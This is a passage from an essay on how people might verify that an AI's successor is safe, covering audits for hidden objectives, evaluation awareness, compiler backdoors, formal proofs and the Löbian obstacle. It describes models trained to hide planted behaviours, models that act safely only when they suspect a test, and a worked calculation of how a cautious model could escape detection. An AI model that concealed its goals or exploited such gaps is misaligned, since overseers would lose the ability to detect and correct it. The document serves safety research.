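The proposer also wanted active enthusiasm to be the minimum standard of approval. Designers should treat quiet acquiescence as a strong sign to stop, and should listen especially hard to people who are appalled and to those who merely defer to the computer. I think this improves on counting votes, since people who defer to the computer add no independent evidence about it. However, if nearly everyone has to be enthusiastic, the AI may not be able to do much. The proposer guessed that an AI acting only where people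 agree would improve everybody's health, make death optional, provide tastier food and give everyone a house.

The last reply was to check how the output was produced. People could question the program's creators, inspect its code and inputs, and repeat the extraction on separate samples. If the seed AI extracts opposite values from two random halves of the same town, something has clearly gone wrong. But repetition doesn't reveal an error that happens every time.

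People could find such an error by inspecting the code and the inputs. But they would then be assessing the seed AI to decide about the target AI, rather than judging the target separately. That may well be the right choice, particularly when the target's future behaviour is too complicated to predict.

### A veto doesn't choose a good target

Thomas Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (LessWrong, November 2023) that developers should not work less hard on deciding what to aim for, even though having a Last Judge in place might make them feel they can. Arbital credits him with finding the flaw in the bargaining version of CEV.

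He gives several ways the veto could fail. The off switch might be built wrong and not work. Reckless people might remove it because they are sure that their goal for the AI is the right one. Sensible people might also disable it. If it repeatedly stops the AI, the team may reasonably but wrongly decide that the switch is faulty. They may then risk disabling it if a rival is about to launch an AI that the team knows would be terrible.

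In Cederborg's most detailed example, the judge is extrapolated from an ordinary person called Steve by working out what he would think if he were much wiser. The designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so their procedure starts from something that resembles Steve but differs from him in an important way. The judge it produces is very intelligent and knows that it didn't start as a human. This makes it uncomfortable about vetoing anything that humans have begun, so it approves the launch even though it understands that the AI's goal is bad.

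No one else stops the launch. The real Steve doesn't see what is wrong with the goal, or he wouldn't have joined the project. The AI, like the genie, may detect the mistake but have no goal of correcting it.

The story is a little contrived, and Cederborg presents it as only one of many possible failures. The general lesson is more convincing. If designers use the same ideas to design the judge and write the specification, one wrong idea can ruin both, and the judge's approval will look like independent confirmation. An ordinary human judge avoids this problem, and would probably notice if a small group of sadists were about to take over the world. But an ordinary judge may veto moral progress, as the abolitionist would have.

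A veto also gives much less assurance when the designers have chosen a poor specification. Honest predictions and the judge's approval raised the chance of a friendly target from 76% to 96%. If a poor specification lowers the starting chance to 10%, the same judge's approval raises it only to about 44%. In *A short summary of what I have been posting about*, Cederborg adds that people could attach a Last Judge to many projects with very different goals, so the idea does little to help them choose between those goals.

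He doesn't oppose having a Last Judge. He compares it to a seatbelt, which makes a sane driver safer but would be extremely dangerous for someone who thought it prevented every injury.

### Looking for hidden goals in trained models

People can test a trained model before giving it any real power, rather than rely on a prediction. They can ask it thousands of questions, put it in invented situations and look at the numbers inside it. So they should at least sometimes be able to discover a bad goal without help from whoever built the model.

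Researchers can measure how well this works with an auditing game, in which someone trains a model to have a concealed goal or habit and an auditor who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025, and later researchers have borrowed several of their methods.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a benchmark, *AuditBench*, with 56 models. They trained a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to play an invented assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, appear only when the right subject comes up.

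The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 example conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the assistant had supposedly behaved this way. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gave the 56 models.

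The auditor was another AI, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at some length, then had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

With nothing but ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful additional tools had a helper model write many different prompts and collect the answers. Three of these tools did better than conversation alone:

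| What the target model had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continue a piece of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Write what the user might say next | 53.2% |
| Continue an answer that the auditor had started for it | 51.6% |

The same three techniques made no difference when the auditor had to think of its own prompts without the helper model, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues repeatedly found that a tool could bring up good evidence and still not help, because the auditor used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right guess.

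Tools that look inside the model were less helpful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on the models that had learned from conversations. Overall success fell to 22.3% with one tool that tries to make a model more honest by changing its internal activity as it answers.

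Different methods also worked better for different problems. Petri, an automated program that tests models in many prepared scenarios, helped the auditor succeed in 41 of 64 attempts to identify models that defer to users, compared with 17 using conversation alone. But for models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, the auditor succeeded 37 times with Petri, compared with 60 using conversation alone. Someone assessing a target AI wouldn't know in advance which kind of problem to look for, so they would be wise to use several methods.

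These results show that an outsider can sometimes find a product's hidden behaviour without its maker's help. They probably understate what a good audit could do, since Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model and had limited time. But the test was easier than the real task in other ways, because the auditor knew there was something to find, had ten guesses, and faced models that had learned to hide a behaviour but weren't planning how to avoid detection. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so the results can't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none.

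The results depended on how the model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool succeeded on more than 80% of attempts with models that had learned it from documents, but gave only modest gains on models that had learned it from conversations, and hardly any once those had the stronger training against confession. So if developers find nothing in a model that their seed AI trained, they need to know how the seed AI trained it to judge how reassuring that is. They could keep complete records of the training themselves, but if they have to ask the seed AI, they are relying on it again.

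### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when people are testing it may behave differently when they aren't. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness." In an early example from 2024, Claude 3 Opus was answering a question about a long document when it wrote that an out-of-place sentence might be a joke or a test of whether it was paying attention.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 records of models in real use, such as conversations with the public and programming sessions. They then asked each of the 12 models which kind of record it was reading. They put the question in up to five ways, because a wording that works well for one model can be nearly useless for another. A record's score is the share of a model's answers that call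 it a test:

P(eval) = (number of "test" answers) / (number of questions asked).

They summarised the results with a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real record, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all announced stronger models since then, so current scores may well be higher.

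These scores, and the models' ranking, can change depending on whose conversations the researchers include, because every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models. Li and colleagues also measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. It might not do so unprompted in the middle of a task, or might not act on the answer.

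Some models do mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs where it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

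A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so its silence offers little reassurance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also reports that in all six models studied, a simple statistical tool could distinguish test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites several experiments in which recognising a test changed what a model did. When researchers inserted thoughts about being tested into a model's reasoning, or removed them, the rate of covert actions changed. Models that mention being tested also often behave more safely. But when other researchers strengthened or weakened models' internal awareness of being tested, the effect varied in size and even in direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model might also behave worse in a test because it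 realises that its actions there have no real consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. A high AUROC shows that a model could behave differently in tests, but other experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters for an assessor. Suppose a model with a bad goal misbehaves in half of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it thinks it is in a test. The assessor runs 100 tests. If the model recognises 80% of them, independently each time, the chance that it behaves perfectly throughout is

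(1 − 0.2 × 0.5)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.00003,

so the assessor will almost certainly catch it. If it recognises 99% of them, the chance rises to about 61%. Present-day recognition is far from perfect, so a large number of varied tests should still expose a careless model.

A cautious model is much harder to catch. It can behave well by default and misbehave only when it is nearly certain that the situation is real, so it doesn't need to recognise tests. Suppose it reaches that certainty in one real task out of 20, but in only one test out of 10,000. A hundred tests would have about a 1% chance of catching it, while a million real tasks would give it around 50,000 opportunities to misbehave. The hospital system might wait until it could see a year of actual payments leaving the budget, which would be very difficult for an assessor to fake.

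A seed AI that writes its target AI's training data could make tests of the target less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that models which learn about evaluations during training may behave more safely even though they never mention being tested. The seed AI could include descriptions of the developers' tests in the training data, either deliberately or because it copied them from published papers. The target AI would then do better on those tests whether or not its goals had improved. Developers can reduce this risk by searching the training data for such descriptions and by keeping some tests where the seed AI can't read them.

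## Can formal verification check the product instead of the builder?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Tests cover only the situations somebody thinks to try, so a cautious model can pass many of them, but a proof can cover every situation. If engineers could prove that the hospital system never diverts its budget, it wouldn't matter whether the system could recognise a test or whether its designer had hidden goals.

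A compiler is a program that builds programs, and people have been thinking about how far to trust compilers since the 1970s.

### Proving the compiler correct

One approach is to prove a theorem about the compiler itself. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this for CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. Their theorem, which a computer has checked, has roughly this form:

for every source program s, if CompCert turns s into machine code m, then m behaves as s prescribes.

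The theorem holds whatever s is for, so CompCert will compile a computer virus as faithfully as a hospital's appointment system. Engineers can therefore establish that this builder carries out its specification without judging whether its products are good.

The theorem covers only one version of the compiler, so anyone who changes the compiler has to repair the proof. A second approach, translation validation, avoids this problem by checking each output. Every time the compiler runs, another program, the validator, tries to prove that the new machine code matches the source code. A bad output will fail this check even if the compiler is full of bugs or its author is malicious. But some correct outputs will fail too, because the validator won't always find a proof.

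Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, was doubtful about comparing source code and machine code automatically. The two are hard to compare because compilers heavily rearrange programs to make them faster. He expected a comparison tool to be about as complex as a compiler, so people would have to trust that tool instead of the compiler.

A proof about a compiler also has to cover the binary that the machine runs. People reason about source code, but some compiler has to translate that code into the binary.

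### A flaw with no trace in the source

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his Turing Award lecture, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) showed how much can go wrong at this point. He began with an old programming exercise, writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra material.

He then described a harmless effect of writing a C compiler in C. Suppose programmers want the compiler to treat \v as a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compile it. The new binary handles \v correctly, so they can replace the 11 in the source with \v itself. Later versions will still work because each binary compiles the number 11 into the next, even though it no longer appears in the source.

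Thompson used the same trick to hide a back door. He changed the compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and compiled it to accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which recognised the source of the compiler and put both changes back in. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both changes from the source. Every compiler people then built from the clean source still had both changes, so every new login program had the back door. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect anyone from untrusted code.

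A seed AI could similarly pass a flaw to the next model through the training data it writes. Developers might then read every line of the training program and find nothing wrong.

The original trick has a reassuring weakness, which Wheeler calls fragility. The corrupted compiler has to recognise the next compiler's source code, so if programmers rewrite that source enough, recognition fails and the flaw disappears at the next compilation. An attacker can make this less likely by having the compiler look for many different patterns. A seed AI that understands code wouldn't need fixed patterns, so rewriting the source would be less likely to remove the flaw.

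### Compiling twice

Wheeler developed a defence that Henry Spencer had suggested in a short post in 1998. It needs a second compiler. Call the suspect binary A, its supposed source code s and the second compiler T, and write c(s, X) for the binary that results from compiling s with X. The steps are:

1. Compile s with A, and check that the result is A again.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = c(s, T).
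3. Compile s with B, and compare the result, c(s, B), with A.

Step 1 only confirms that A can rebuild itself exactly, which a corrupted compiler can also do. In step 2, B will usually be a different file from A because T translates programs in its own way. But if T works properly, B behaves as s specifies, and so does A if nobody has tampered with it. Two compilers that behave identically must produce identical files from the same source, so the result of step 3 should match A bit for bit. If A contains the hidden login flaw, B won't, and the files will differ.

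T doesn't have to be especially trustworthy. It can be very slow, and it can even contain a malicious flaw, as long as the flaw doesn't affect this job. To escape detection, an attacker would also have to corrupt T so that it inserts the right flaw when it compiles s. The defender can make this difficult by choosing a T written by different people, or an old one that runs on a different kind of machine.

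*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) formally proves that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrates it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a small compiler with a malicious flaw. If the files match, the binary corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read the source to find out whether it does anything harmful.

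The same test would be very useful for a seed AI, but it's hard to see how it could work with trained models. The comparison depends on source code that determines exactly what the compiler does, and nobody has such code for what a neural network has learned. Even with it, two reliable seed AIs could write different targets from the same specification. Developers could still ask an unrelated model to build a second hospital system and look for differences in how the two behave. Any difference would be worth investigating, but agreement would mean less, particularly if both models had learned from much the same text.

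### Code that comes with a proof

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the machine. Users sometimes want to run their own code inside it because the code runs faster there, but a stranger's code could crash the machine or read private data. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* describes a kernel that accepts a stranger's code if it comes with a proof of its safety. A digital signature would show only who produced the code, and Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* points out that even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously.

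The method works like this:

1. The kernel's owner publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations that outside code may perform and the conditions for each.
2. The producer writes the code, along with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel derives a logical statement from the code and the policy. If the statement is true, the code is safe.
4. A small program checks that the producer's proof really proves this statement. If it does, the kernel can run the code as often as it likes without checking again.

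In one of Necula's examples, the code uses a loop to add up the numbers in a list. At the start of each round, one part of the processor's memory holds a valid list and another holds an integer. The producer has to prove that this is true when the loop begins, that each round keeps it true, and that the code therefore finishes with an integer.

The producer has to find the proof, which can be very hard. Checking it is quick, and the core of the checker can fit into a couple of pages of code. The owner has to trust this checker and the policy, but not the producer. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it passes, the altered code is still safe. The proofs also removed the need for slow precautions. Necula and Lee wrote small programs for sorting network traffic that ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in a standard system, which had to interpret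 its programs step by step.

This is close to what one would want from a seed AI. It could design the target AI, write the proof and give both to people, who would need only a trusted checker, whatever the seed AI's goals were.

However, the proof guarantees only what the policy specifies. In the list example, the policy requires the code to read only valid memory and to return an integer if it finishes, so code that ignored the list and always returned 0 would pass.

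### What Rice's theorem rules out

An even better checker, one that could determine whether any program was safe without a proof from the builder, is impossible. In 1953, the mathematician H. G. Rice proved a theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

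To see why, suppose the hospital system uses its idle time to test Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been trying to prove this since 1742. The system tests one even number after another and diverts the budget if it ever finds a counterexample. A checker can't correctly classify this system as safe or unsafe without settling the conjecture.

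No checker can determine, for every program, whether it is safe. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, we could build an otherwise safe hospital system that runs the program in the background and diverts the budget if the program stops. That system is safe only if the program never stops, so a perfect safety checker could do what Turing showed was impossible.

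Rice's theorem only rules out a checker that gives the right yes-or-no answer for every program. It doesn't prevent people from proving that a particular hospital system is safe, or from building a checker that sometimes answers "not proven". But a checker that always gives some answer and never approves an unsafe system will fail to approve some safe ones.

Properties of the code itself are often easy to check. For example, if the code can affect the world only through certain instructions, and none of them makes payments, it can't pay anyone. Engineers can often get the behaviour they want by requiring the code to have a simple feature that guarantees it.

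Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applied Rice's theorem to agents and proved that no general procedure can determine whether an agent will always follow certain kinds of rules. In his model, an agent alternately receives inputs and acts, choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far. The rules divide all possible histories into good and bad ones. The proof covers rules that forbid something but always leave the agent at least one permitted action, whatever happens next.

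In 2016, Jilk agreed that people could still prove by hand that a particular agent follows the rules. This is easy for an agent that never does anything, if the rules allow inaction. But people would need a new proof for every change to the code, and for an agent that learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might ever experience. Jilk was thinking of people working with some help from software. A seed AI could do much of this work, since a proof checker gives the same result whoever found the proof.

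He also considered a "governor", a simple program that examines each action before the agent takes it. If the rules forbid the action, the governor substitutes a permitted one. For example, it could block any payment from the hospital to a company that isn't on an approved list. People would have to verify the governor only once, even if the rest of the system kept learning.

The governor is harder to apply when an agent builds a successor, because the rules must then cover which programs the agent may start, and no procedure can determine in general whether a new program would always follow the rules. Jilk suggested requiring each successor to use the same governor. But then the successor must also have the same kinds of input and output, with the same meanings, so a hospital system that began to drive ambulances would need a new governor. He also wasn't sure that a procedure could always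 determine whether a series of actions amounted to installing the governor properly.

### Can a proof of safety survive an update?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that these limits are much more serious for AGI, which it defines as a system that can run any computation and keep rewriting itself. The preprint partly responds to a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI to finite machines that are certain to stop. In principle, people could check everything such a machine might do.

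He replies that this works for one fixed machine but not for all possible finite machines at once, and a system that modifies itself might turn into any of them. Even one machine can have too many cases to check one by one. If a hospital system bases a decision on 100 yes-or-no facts, there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. A proof can still cover all the combinations together. For example, if the code has no way of making payments, a proof can show that the system will never make one without checking each combination of facts.

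His main new theorem is about updates. An update rule takes any system and produces its next version. He makes three assumptions about it:

- What the next version does depends only on what the present version does, and not on its code.
- A system that does nothing counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
- The rule turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one.

He then proves that no procedure can tell, for every system, whether its status (safe or unsafe) stays the same after the update.

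This doesn't support his conclusion that, even if we know a system is safe now, no procedure can determine in advance whether it will be safe after the next update. Suppose the rule replaces every system with the same unsafe one. This meets all three assumptions, yet we can easily tell that the next version will be unsafe. The theorem still holds for this rule only because it also covers systems whose present status we don't know.

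The conclusion does follow if we reverse one of the assumptions. Suppose doing nothing is safe and remains safe after the update, but the update makes some other safe system, Q, unsafe. For any program, we can build a system that runs the program first and behaves like Q if it stops. If the program never stops, the system does nothing forever. The system is safe in either case, but its next version is safe only if the program never stops, and no procedure can determine that for every program.

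So the conclusion is right for many update rules, and developers shouldn't expect to find a procedure that can judge every possible update. But they can limit which updates they accept. Gumbau Mezquita grants that his theorem may not apply if a system can choose only from a short list of permitted changes, though this would somewhat reduce its ability to improve.

He goes too far in claiming that safety can be certified in a lasting way only for systems that have stopped changing what they do. Suppose the first hospital system has a proof that it never diverts the budget, and a trusted checker blocks any update without the same proof for the new version. Then every version has the property, even though nobody can predict what later versions will be like. If no proof is found, the system stays as it is. A new version also has to wait for the checker to finish before it starts work, because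 until then it would be acting without a valid proof.

### A tower of supervisors

A developer who can't check an AGI might ask a second AGI to audit the first, a third to audit the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the last auditor is always unchecked, however many are added. A supervisor weaker than the system it audits will have blind spots, and one strong enough to have none must be an AGI itself, so it needs checking too.

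This is a good objection to a tower in which every supervisor rewrites itself, as his theorem assumes. But a proof checker can be a small program that never changes and that people can read in full. It doesn't need to be as intelligent as the system it checks, because the builder does the difficult thinking and writes it down as a proof. If the first supervisor is such a checker, the tower can stop there.

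The argument about blind spots doesn't apply to a proof checker either. It assumes that a weak supervisor can only watch what a system does on a limited set of inputs. Testing has this weakness, because for any finite set of tests that a builder knows in advance, there is a program that passes all of them and misbehaves on every other input. But a proof checker is given the code and a proof that covers every input. For example, if a program's only instruction is to print 0, we can tell from the code what it will print on any input without running it.

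### What provable designs cost

The best answer to these impossibility results is therefore to confine the seed AI to designs that come with proofs. This approach has worked for some substantial software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that its developers proved correct against a formal specification.

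Requiring proofs means giving up safe designs whose safety nobody can prove. Suppose a seed AI considers 1,000 designs for the hospital system, of which 900 are safe, and finds proofs for 30. The checker rejects the 100 unsafe designs, along with 870 safe ones. If the best of the remaining 30 treats patients almost as well as the best of the 900, little is lost. But the best design might use a large neural network to read X-rays, while the 30 might all follow simple written rules and miss many tumours. A rival company that didn't insist on proofs would then have the better product.

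Proofs are particularly hard to get for systems that learn. Some learning methods have mathematical guarantees, but Russell and colleagues say these mostly apply under rather unrealistic conditions and even then need impractically large amounts of data.

Engineers can make verification easier by dividing a system into parts. The neural network could read the X-rays without any proof, while a small verified program controlled the money. This protects the budget well, but the network could still miss a patient's tumour.

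With proof-carrying code, the producer can also save effort by changing a program to make it easier to prove safe, for example by adding a check before each use of memory. Necula doubted that large programs could be proved safe after they were finished, and preferred compilers that build the proof as they translate the code. A seed AI could likewise build the proof as it builds the target, choosing each part to make the proof easier. That will probably be much easier than looking for a proof about an enormous network that has already been trained.

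### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a general version of this arrangement for AI, with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, including how uncertain that description is. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may establish a low probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

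A compiler hardly needs a world model. As Russell and colleagues explain, people define the correctness of ordinary software in relation to a machine whose workings they know. An AI acts in places that its designers know only in part, so any theorem about it has to take this form:

if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the AI's behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ.

Even if the proof is correct, the AI can still do harm if φ is false or ψ isn't what people wanted. For the hospital system, φ might include the assumption that every company on the approved list is a genuine supplier. If one of them is a front for a computing hardware seller, the system can divert the budget without contradicting the proof.

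A small error in φ can matter much more than the proof suggests. Suppose a team proves that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million per year, according to the world model. The team also thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, in which case the risk is 10%. The real risk is then about

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher than the proven figure. To bring the risk down, the team would have to improve the model, because a better proof would make almost no difference.

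Jilk had already raised the main objection to relying on a world model. Physics is incomplete, and small differences can grow until prediction fails even in well-understood systems, such as three bodies attracting each other by gravity. An AI also deals with people, and models of psychology and society are far worse than models of physics. He concluded that nobody could prove that a general AI's actions would turn out well, and that researchers should stop talking as if such a proof might be possible.

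This argument is convincing about certainty, but a useful world model doesn't have to predict everything. An engineer can show that a bridge will hold without knowing which cars will cross it, if their total weight is limited. Jilk accepts that formal methods can help in narrow, well-regulated settings, and may give some confidence that one approach to general AI is safer than another. The hospital's payments are probably a narrow enough setting, but advising a government on which hospitals to close probably isn't, because the result depends on how millions of people respond.

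Russell and colleagues mention that developers could avoid modelling the world by proving only that the system acts correctly given the information it has. Jilk objects that this verifies intentions and leaves out the hard part. He imagines a component that is meant to report whether the AI intends to choose a good or a bad action, but that developers build to always report a good one. They can easily prove that it does, but the rest of the AI can still choose bad actions.

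If a seed AI writes the world model as well as the target, people have to trust it to get the model right. It can leave out the supplier that is really a front and still supply a valid proof. The simulator in the four-step test had the same weakness. People can let the seed AI find proofs without trusting it, but they have to write the world model and the specification themselves, or check them very carefully.

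### Friendliness has no formal specification

A compiler's specification relates the meaning of a source program to the behaviour of a machine, and mathematicians can define both. If two engineers disagree about whether a compilation was correct, they can look up the rules of the language. A specification of friendliness would have to relate a machine's behaviour to what people want, which nobody has a set of rules to define.

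A better proof can't close this gap. Russell and colleagues note that even in ordinary software, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. The developers who asked for as few recorded deaths as possible could correct their request but couldn't prove the new one was right, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

Even a rule that almost everyone accepts is hard to formalize. Jilk discusses "never kill a human", assuming that the AI can always tell who is human. If the developers list the ways of killing people, the list will be incomplete, and an AI that gains something from a death will find a method that isn't on it. If they forbid the AI to cause a death, they have to define "cause". A doctor who gives the last ventilator to one patient may partly cause another patient's death, and most people wouldn't want the hospital system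 to refuse to allocate ventilators.

Some properties that matter for safety are much easier to state than friendliness. A developer building an AI for a hospital could ask the seed AI for proofs that the target will stop within one second of a shutdown signal, that it can't read patients' records without a doctor's authorisation, and that it can't send money to a company that isn't on the approved list. These proofs would be useful, and people could check them without trusting the seed AI. But a target AI that met all three conditions could still persuade the hospital's finance director to add a company to the list.

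## Can an AI prove that its successor is safe?

If a seed AI improves itself many times a day, people won't have time to examine every new version. The AI could require a proof that each change is safe before making it. An assessor would then need to examine only the first version, since each version would check the next. But an AI that relies on formal proofs has great difficulty trusting a successor that relies on them too.

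### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The design in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* starts with a program that tries to solve whatever problem the users set, though it may do so quite badly. A proof searcher runs alongside it, working from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's entire initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The searcher systematically tries pairs of programs and proofs. If a proof shows that running its paired program would rewrite the machine in a way that increases expected utility, the machine runs that program. The rewrite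 can change anything, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the searcher finds a way to make a hospital system twice as fast. It might find something better tomorrow, so the proof also has to show that making this change now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is the best possible one overall. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he adds that if there is no provably useful change, people won't find one either. This is true only of people who limit themselves to proofs from the same axioms. Engineers usually improve programs by trying a change and measuring the result, without waiting for a proof.

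The machine also has trouble proving that a change is useful if the change affects how it will make later changes, because it has to prove something about improvements it hasn't found yet.

### Approving a successor that one can't predict

An AI that wants a smarter successor has to approve it by reasoning about how the successor makes decisions, without knowing what those decisions will be. If the AI could work out all of them in advance, the successor could hardly be any smarter, just as a chess player who could predict an opponent's every move could play equally well herself. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who argued that people can't foresee what minds smarter than their own will do.

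Similarly, a hospital board appointing a surgeon can't predict which cuts she will make in an operation next year, but it can find out where she trained and how she approaches difficult cases.

An AI that reasons by proof can show that its successor is safe by proving statements about all of the successor's possible actions at once. For example, it might read the successor's code and prove that the successor never makes a payment without first finding a proof that the payment is safe. The AI can do this without predicting what any of the payments will be.

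Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied AIs like this in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A design "tiles" if an agent with that design is willing to build successors that share it, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

### The Löbian obstacle

Let A be the present hospital system and B the successor it might build. Both follow the same rule, which is to take an action only after finding a proof in the theory T that the action is safe. T consists of the usual axioms for arithmetic and a description of the hospital. (In the 2013 draft, the proof has to show that the action either achieves the goal or changes nothing important.)

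Write □φ for "T contains a proof of φ". By reading B's code, A can easily prove that

if B takes action x, then □(x is safe).

But to approve B, A needs to know that

if B takes action x, then x is safe.

To get from the first statement to the second, A needs the principle that if T proves φ, then φ is true (□φ → φ). Since A can't predict which actions B will take, it needs this principle for every action B might take.

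This requires more of A than acting on T's proofs, which it already does. The last line of a proof that A finds is φ, so A can use φ directly, but if B finds the proof, A knows only that a proof exists.

In 1955, the mathematician Martin Löb proved that T can't supply the missing principle, except where A has no need of it:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ.

Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as Thompson's program printed its own source code. Let L be the sentence "If T contains a proof of L, then φ." Then:

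1. From the way we constructed L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. Since T proves this, T can also prove that it does: □(L → (□L → φ)).
3. Anyone who has a proof of an implication and a proof of its first half can combine them into a proof of its second half. T can prove this as well, so it proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
4. Checking a proof is a routine calculation that T can reproduce, so T proves □L → □□L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give □L → □φ.
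6. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 5, this gives □L → φ.
7. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
8. Since T has proved L, it can also prove □L.
9. Steps 6 and 8 give φ.

The argument works for any φ. If T proved □φ → φ for every statement φ, it would prove every statement, including that 0 = 1 and that emptying the hospital's bank account is safe. When φ is "0 = 1", the theorem gives Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

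A can therefore trust B's proof that an action is safe only if A could prove it without B. To prove B safe, A would have to check B's possible decisions one by one, which Vingean reflection was meant to avoid. Even if B is safe, A can't prove it by relying on B's proofs.

People who trust T can reason in a stronger theory that includes the principle that T's proofs are right, and conclude that B is safe. A can still prove things that don't depend on B's reasoning, such as that B's code contains no instruction for making payments. The obstacle arises when B's good behaviour depends on B's own proofs and A has to prove that B will behave well using T alone.

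Suppose we relax the rule so that A may take any "acceptable" action, where an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable. This rule permits every action, not just those that T can prove safe. By the definition, T proves of each action that if it is provably acceptable, then it is acceptable. Löb's theorem then implies that T proves the action acceptable, so A could empty the bank account immediately.

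### Trusting a weaker successor

A theory can prove that a weaker theory's proofs are right. Let T<sub>1</sub> be T plus the principle that T's proofs are right, let T<sub>2</sub> be T<sub>1</sub> plus the same principle about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that reasons in T<sub>5</sub> can then approve a successor that reasons in T<sub>4</sub>.

The drawback is that an AI can approve only finitely many successors this way. An AI that starts with T<sub>1000</sub> and rewrites itself every hour will reach T in about six weeks, and then can't approve any more successors of this kind. Starting with a theory that includes all of the infinitely many theories in the list doesn't remove the limit, because the first successor would have to use a particular one, perhaps T<sub>1,000,000</sub>, and the countdown would begin from there. Logicians have much longer lists, but every descent through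 them still ends after finitely many steps.

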